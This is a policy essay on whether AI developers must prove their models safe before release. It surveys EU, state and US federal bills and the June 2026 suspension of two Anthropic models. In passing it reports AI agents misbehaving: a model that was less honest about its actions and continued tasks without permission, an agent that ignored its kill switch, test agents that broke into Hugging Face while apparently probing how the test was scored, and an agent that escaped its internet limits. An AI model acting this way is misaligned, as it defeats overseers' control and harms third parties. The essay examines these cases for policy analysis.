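A safety standard well short of proof can still stop a release, which makes the dilemma less severe. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, whom thezvi quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though nobody had proved it safe. The company's standard was therefore neither a ban nor a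 formality, but the company set it for itself and outsiders could not enforce it.

A better standard would rise with the system's capability. The maker of a spam filter would have to show almost nothing. The developer of an ordinary chatbot could rely on tests, because its failures would be visible and survivable. A model that could help somebody build a weapon would need a safety case that independent critics had tried to refute. For an agent that can outplan its overseers, the developer would need, in addition to tests, evidence that does not yet exist about the agent's inner workings or its training.

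OpenAI now supports something along these lines. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, asked for mandatory regulation based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building anything more powerful, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

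Such a rule requires someone to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but further training could make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction. A model might also gain a dangerous ability between measurements, so the safeguards would have to be ready for the capability level above the one last measured.

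A standard that gets stricter as the possible harm grows can also become too strict for any developer to meet. Suppose the public tolerated one expected death from each system. A system that could kill at most 100 people would then be acceptable at a risk of 1%, and one that could kill a million at a risk of one in a million. A system that could kill everyone would need a risk below one in eight billion. No developer can show that today. Even if a safety argument had only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1% if it was, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths. The public could accept a higher risk for the sake of people like Bernard, or it could forbid those systems until the evidence improves. Defenders of the right who choose to forbid them are asking for a ban, as the objector suspected, but only on systems that could kill everyone.

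## What do AI laws now require, and who has to prove it?

By December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state had banned systems that could kill everyone or required developers to prove, before release, that their most powerful models were safe. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into producing evidence and persuading whoever decides. AI laws have begun to require developers to produce evidence, but a government that wants to stop a model usually still has to do the persuading.

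### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as programs that rank job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must check that it meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The company therefore has to show safety before sale, although in most cases it does the judging itself. European lawmakers have postponed this duty until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

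General-purpose models, which can do many tasks, come under separate rules. Companies that make the most powerful ones must test them, reduce any serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they send the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market, explaining why they consider its remaining risks acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not have to wait for approval. The most powerful models will therefore face a less strict test before sale than a program that ranks job applicants, even if they might help someone make a biological weapon.

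California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model by the time they release it. Anthropic supported the bill, noting that it and many of its competitors already did this. The law helps by making developers' promises enforceable, but a company that promises little can comply easily.

New York's legislature went further in 2025 with the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later agreed to drop that ban, and the version that takes effect in January 2027 closely follows California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that across the states, too, the strictest bills have failed and those that mirror what companies already do have become law.

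Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, was voluntary. A developer could ask a state-approved private body to certify its model and would get some protection from lawsuits in return.

| Law | What must be shown | By whom | To whom | Before which event | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | That the system meets the safety requirements | The provider | Usually itself, sometimes an approved inspector | Sale or first use | National regulators, mostly afterwards |
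| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Test results and steps to reduce risk | The provider | The AI Office | Release, under the voluntary code | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a risk report on each model | Large developers | The public and the state | Release | Nobody |
| California SB 813, as introduced | That the model meets a certifier's standards | Developers who volunteer | A private certifier | None | Nobody |
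| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Large developers | The public and the state | Release | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus compliance with the framework | Large developers | The public, the state and an auditor | Release for the reports, none for the audit | Nobody |

"Nobody" means the statute gives no official the power to block a model for being dangerous. The states can fine a developer for breaking its promises or hiding an incident. Only the European rules for high-risk systems come close to requiring proof of safety, and they mostly cover discrimination and accidents rather than catastrophe.

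### The bills before Congress

Congress recessed for the November 2026 midterm elections without passing a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The main bipartisan proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

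This bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, much as the states do. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see the company's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether its precautions were adequate. But a developer could release a model without waiting for the verifier's approval.

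The bill's test of adequate precautions also requires less than safety. A developer would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Bernard's cure would therefore count in favour of endangering Ann. Nick Bostrom makes the same kind of calculation, and on his assumptions a system that might cure ageing could pass even with a very high risk of killing everyone.

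The FRONTIER Act would, however, let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model before proving anything. After a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order a halt to the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The government would still have the burden of proof, and a developer would never have to prove its model safe in order to release it.

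The outside checks would also take time to begin. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the department issued its first licence 180 days later, the developers' deadline would fall in mid-2028. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation on similar grounds, arguing that the duties they list form a sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

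A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a halt to other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process ready. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains as forced and permanent closure.

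The review process might give the public something like a right to safety assurance, depending on what developers had to show. The ban would not, because it would apply even to a system shown to be safe. It would also cover any system that matched human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale do.

Anthropic's proposal became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains how it would work. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, imminent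 risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

| Proposal | What must be shown | By whom, to whom | Before which event | Who could stop a model | Who would have to persuade whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk reports, audits and verifiers' findings | Developers and verifiers, to the public and the Commerce Department | Release for the risk reports; the rest on a schedule | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary, at a hearing after the model stops |
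| Sanders and Casar's bill | Whatever the new agency's review requires | Developers, to the agency | Advanced development and deployment | The new agency | Not settled in the summary |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, public reports and outside evaluation | Developers and evaluators, to the public and the Commerce Department | New models for the public reports; evaluations are periodic | A federal judge | The Commerce Department, before the model stops |

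Two other proposals were circulating. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had not released the text of theirs when Semafor described it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, announces a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require developers to keep the technical ability to carry it out. That ability matters to the other bills too. In one of the year's incidents, an OpenAI agent did not respond to its "kill switch" and staff had to stop it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

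### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Anthropic's threshold drew the loudest protest. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports critics' complaint that technology companies would be setting acceptable body counts and putting a price on human life. The complaint is partly a misunderstanding, because the government would need to show a risk of more than 50 casualties, not wait for them to occur. Anthropic also didn't invent the figures. They match those in California's SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act, the latter of which many of the same critics prefer.

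Any such threshold still has an awkward result. Suppose one model is certain to kill 40 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody on Earth. The first stays below the threshold. The second is far above it, with 8,000 expected deaths, but a judge might not consider so unlikely a disaster foreseeable or imminent.

The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle than the number of deaths. A model that escaped its developer's control might do nothing harmful for a year. If the judge took "imminent" to mean that the deaths must be near, the government would lose until it was probably too late. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under that definition, the risk could be present today even if the harm was a year away.

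*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from trying. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the think tank Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators would not need a licence, so they would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

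Anthropic's earlier proposals are probably the best argument against its draft. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), suggested several ways to block unsafe models. In one, an agency could prohibit a developer from releasing further models if the developer had not published the required evaluations, or if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. The government would only have to point out that the developer had not produced proper evidence, rather than prove that a disaster was coming. This is much closer to what a right to safety assurance requires.

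The draft has defenders. Bullock also called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft omits some things the company wants in law. He pointed out that some members of Congress will support a bill only if it also limits regulation, and promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Cimino's full statement and replies that a compromise this weak should never have been the company's opening offer.

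A better defence is that an official could abuse the power to switch off a company's main product, either to punish a company that had criticised the president or to help a competitor. A judge would at least ask for reasons. That is a good argument for involving a court, but not for making the court decide whether a catastrophe is imminent. Judges are used to deciding whether a company has done what the law requires. They could rule on whether a qualified evaluator had examined a model, and wouldn't have to predict what the model would do.

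### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the government forced two models off the market without using any of these laws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreigner use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive technology. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

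The government had cited a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and said that almost no new model could meet such a standard if officials applied it to the whole industry. Neither side had a legal test to appeal to. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to write a proper one. The Hungarian news outlet Mandiner reports that Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the shutdown bill, also thought it awkward that the department had to rely on an export law.

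Both sides of the argument about the threshold can cite this episode. People who want strong powers can point out that the government acted quickly, and that under Anthropic's draft it would first have had to persuade a judge of an imminent catastrophe. People who fear those powers can point out that the Pentagon had already banned the company in February and that Anthropic was suing the government for unlawful retaliation. Whatever the motive, the order did little for a right to safety assurance, because officials did not have to publish their evidence before deciding that the models were too dangerous to use or, later, that they were not.

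The Trump administration otherwise preferred voluntary measures. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the president signed an order that month asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord under which each company would have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a member of the public would have no claim against a company that dismissed its auditor.

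### Harm before release

Most of these laws focus on release, but some of the worst failures of 2026 happened before that stage. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, including unreleased models, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

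According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident disclosed by leading developers has caused widespread deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage. But a right that began only at release would not have protected Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act has the same gap, because it exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. California's law goes further, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifiers would also examine internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model during development.

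Even that power would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so a regulator would not have known to suspend the model before then.

The incident also exposes a gap in the right to safety assurance. The right covers a company's internal use of its AI, but a company testing a model is still trying to find out whether anyone should use it. If the duty to show safety began only once the model was put to use, it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

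A law cannot sensibly require a developer to show that a model is safe before testing it, because the developer needs the tests to find out. Laboratories that study smallpox face a similar problem. Sensibly, they have to show that the virus cannot get out before they work with it, rather than that it is harmless. The law could likewise require an AI developer to show, before a dangerous test, that the model will stay contained even if it tries to escape, and that someone will notice quickly if it does.

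The developer would then need more evidence at each later stage, matched to what the model was about to gain access to. Before letting its own staff rely on the model, it would have to show that it could monitor the model's work and undo the model's mistakes. Before release, it would need a case that covered possible misuse by strangers.

Containment is also hard to prove. OpenAI mistakenly thought its agents were isolated, so a company's description of its safeguards is not enough, and an independent party should try to defeat them before the test begins. The same problem limits Bostrom's advice to build a superintelligence quickly and study it during a pause, because the pause is safe only if the system stays contained.

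### If other countries do not ask for proof

On one view, a country that respects its citizens' right to safety assurance makes them less safe. If the United States required proof of safety and China did not, American developers might spend two years collecting evidence while a Chinese competitor finished a similar system with fewer precautions. Americans would then face the danger anyway and would also have lost the lead.

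The objection is strong if the other country will go ahead whatever happens. But since 2023, companies in China have had to carry out a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. The authorities care mostly about forbidden political content, not loss of control. Still, they have shown that a country can put conditions on release and remain one of the two leading AI powers.

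Whether the objection succeeds also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose powerful AI offers two countries benefits worth 100 points in total. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If one rushes while the other waits for proof of safety, the first gets 70 and the second gets 30. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both wait. If the danger is moderate, that risk rises to 10% when one rushes and 15% when both do. If the danger is grave, it rises to 40% and 50% respectively.

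| | Both wait | One rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger | 49 each | 63 for the one that rushes, 27 for the other | 42.5 each |
| Grave danger | 49 each | 42 for the one that rushes, 18 for the other | 25 each |

If the danger is moderate, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and get 42.5, though each would get 49 if both waited. If the danger is grave, a country that expects its rival to wait should wait too, because 49 is better than 42. It would rush only if it feared that its rival was about to. With these figures, waiting becomes the better response to a waiting rival once the risk from one country rushing passes 30%.

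So an agreement between governments that believe the danger is grave may need little more than inspection, since each mainly wants to know that the other has stopped. If the danger is moderate, the agreement also has to make cheating less profitable. If other countries withheld chips and customers from a country that cheated, and this cut its share from 70 to 54, rushing would be worth slightly less than waiting. Sanders and Casar propose something like this, combining international agreements with export controls.

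Inspectors could look for the huge data centres where companies train the most powerful models. These use as much electricity as a city and are full of specialised chips that few firms can make. An inspector could count the chips, compare the power bill with the owner's account of the work done there, and ask for records of large training runs. Rival states have accepted more intrusive checks. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

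AI is harder to inspect than missiles in some ways. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that recommends films, and inspectors cannot count copies of software as they can count missiles. In its June framework, Anthropic also expects that developers may eventually need less computing power to train dangerous models. Inspecting large data centres might therefore work for some years and then begin to fail. The missile treaty also broke down eventually, when the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

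A developer might argue that it should launch first because it is more careful than its rivals. If a careless company is certain to launch a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a careful company can prevent that by launching one with a 10% chance, everyone has reason to prefer the careful company's launch. But the careful company has to show that its system is safer, that the other launch is coming, and that its own would prevent it. This argument makes evidence more important, because every company in a race thinks it is the careful one.

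### When companies stop by themselves

Developers have sometimes paused work without a law or treaty requiring it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

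These pauses weaken the claim that any delay would be ruinous, because OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting the run it had held back. But the pauses lasted weeks, whereas showing that a superintelligence is safe could take years, and the companies themselves decided when they had done enough. On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused much of the other work on its most capable models. A second pause so soon suggests that the earlier precautions were inadequate, though no outsider had been able to insist on better ones.

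The companies also mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if the failure killed everyone. And the public can't count on a company to stop when its rivals are close behind. Transformer reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer promise to do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, but it had no obligation to.
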